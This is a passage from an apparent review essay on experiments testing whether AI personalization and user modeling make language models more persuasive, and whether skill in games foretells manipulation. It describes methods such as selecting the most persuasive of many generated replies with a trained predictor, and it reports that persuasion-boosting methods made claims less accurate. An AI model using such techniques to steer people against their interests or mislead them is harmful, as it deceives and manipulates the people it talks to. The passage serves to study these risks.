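| Yazan and colleagues | 407 | Work or studies, hobbies | Less persuasive in a neutral tone |
| Rahman and colleagues | 240 | Demographics and values | Odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking multiplied by 2.04 (1.23 to 3.38) |
| Wei and colleagues | 24 | Heart rate and pupil size | Odds of moving towards the chatbot multiplied by 3.20 (1.50 to 6.80) |

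In the debate experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of winning greater agreement. In the original version, which many people know, they also reported that it significantly outperformed GPT-4 without the information. They corrected a calculation error in an *Author Correction* in September 2026, and the advantage over GPT-4 without the information is not statistically significant (*P* = 0.07), so the experiment doesn't establish that the personal information helped.

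The largest effects come from the smallest experiments, which is a reason to suspect them, since a small experiment reaches statistical significance only if it happens to find a large effect. Wei and colleagues also changed two things at once, because the chatbot received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone only when it received the sensor readings. The donation gain is about a quarter of a cent per appeal, and that figure pools appeals by people and by AI.

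Rahman and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss because they registered their plan in advance and the AI gave everyone the same evidence and recommendation, changing only the framing and emphasis. The share of people who revised their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Participants felt more influenced but did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or more often correct. Matching the AI's style to their personality had no reliable effect. Tailoring helped here and hardly at all in the political experiment, perhaps because a choice of investments depends on a person's circumstances and values, while the case for a national policy is much the same for everyone.

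A wrong model can also do harm, as in poker. In Caffier and colleagues' first study, appeals written for the wrong kind of person raised less money. Yazan and colleagues found that tailored explanations reduced persuasion even though the personal details were correct. When the AI also adopted a warm tone, the explanations no longer reduced persuasion, but they did no better than a plain, neutral answer.

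Other methods added more than personal information did in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiment. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the program generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.32 points for open models and about 0.63 for commercial ones. Like the trained adversaries described earlier, this method relied on a model of how people in general respond.

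The amount of information AI provides seems to explain much of its persuasive strength. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. The AI averaged 294 words a reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. Its lead was 4.1 points after the debaters had trained against it, and the lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length.

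### From games to manipulation

Someone who thinks that the game results foretell manipulation could argue as follows:

1. People's choices follow habits that they can't fully notice or suppress.
2. A program can learn how people in general respond and use this to steer individuals it has never met.
3. People's responses to arguments depend on habits of the same kind.
4. Programs can test more variations and keep longer records than any human persuader.

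If all four premises are true, programs that model people better will also become better at changing what people believe and do, including against their own interests. The experiments with games directly support the first two premises. The third is the doubtful one, though the success of the model trained to predict changes of mind is some evidence for it. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, 20 of 33 tests of tailored messages showed a significant advantage, which is further evidence. Weak results so far may also reflect weak methods. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), who found no benefit from tailoring political messages, stress in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that their result might be a lower bound on what AI can do.

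The opposing argument starts from the differences:

1. In the games, programs had a few fixed moves, a clear score after every round and often hundreds of rounds with the same person.
2. A persuader gets few attempts and slow, noisy feedback, and the listener can leave, check a claim or ask somebody else.
3. The two sides' interests partly coincide, so a change of mind is not in itself a loss.
4. Information about the individual added very little in the largest experiment.

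On this view, skill at predicting someone's next throw is little evidence of an ability to manipulate them. The point about shared interests seems right, so a shift in opinion can't measure exploitation the way a score can. The point about feedback is weaker for a company whose chatbot talks to the same people every day.

The evidence on personal information is also narrow, because most of these experiments gave the program only a short profile, such as a person's age and politics. The programs that won at rock-paper-scissors instead had a record of how each opponent had responded to previous moves. A closer test would have an AI argue with the same people over many sessions, with access to its record of earlier sessions for only half of those people.

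Manipulation also doesn't require a model of the individual. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the training and prompting methods that made language models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A listener who receives 25 factual claims in one conversation can't easily check them all, even if the program knows nothing about the listener.
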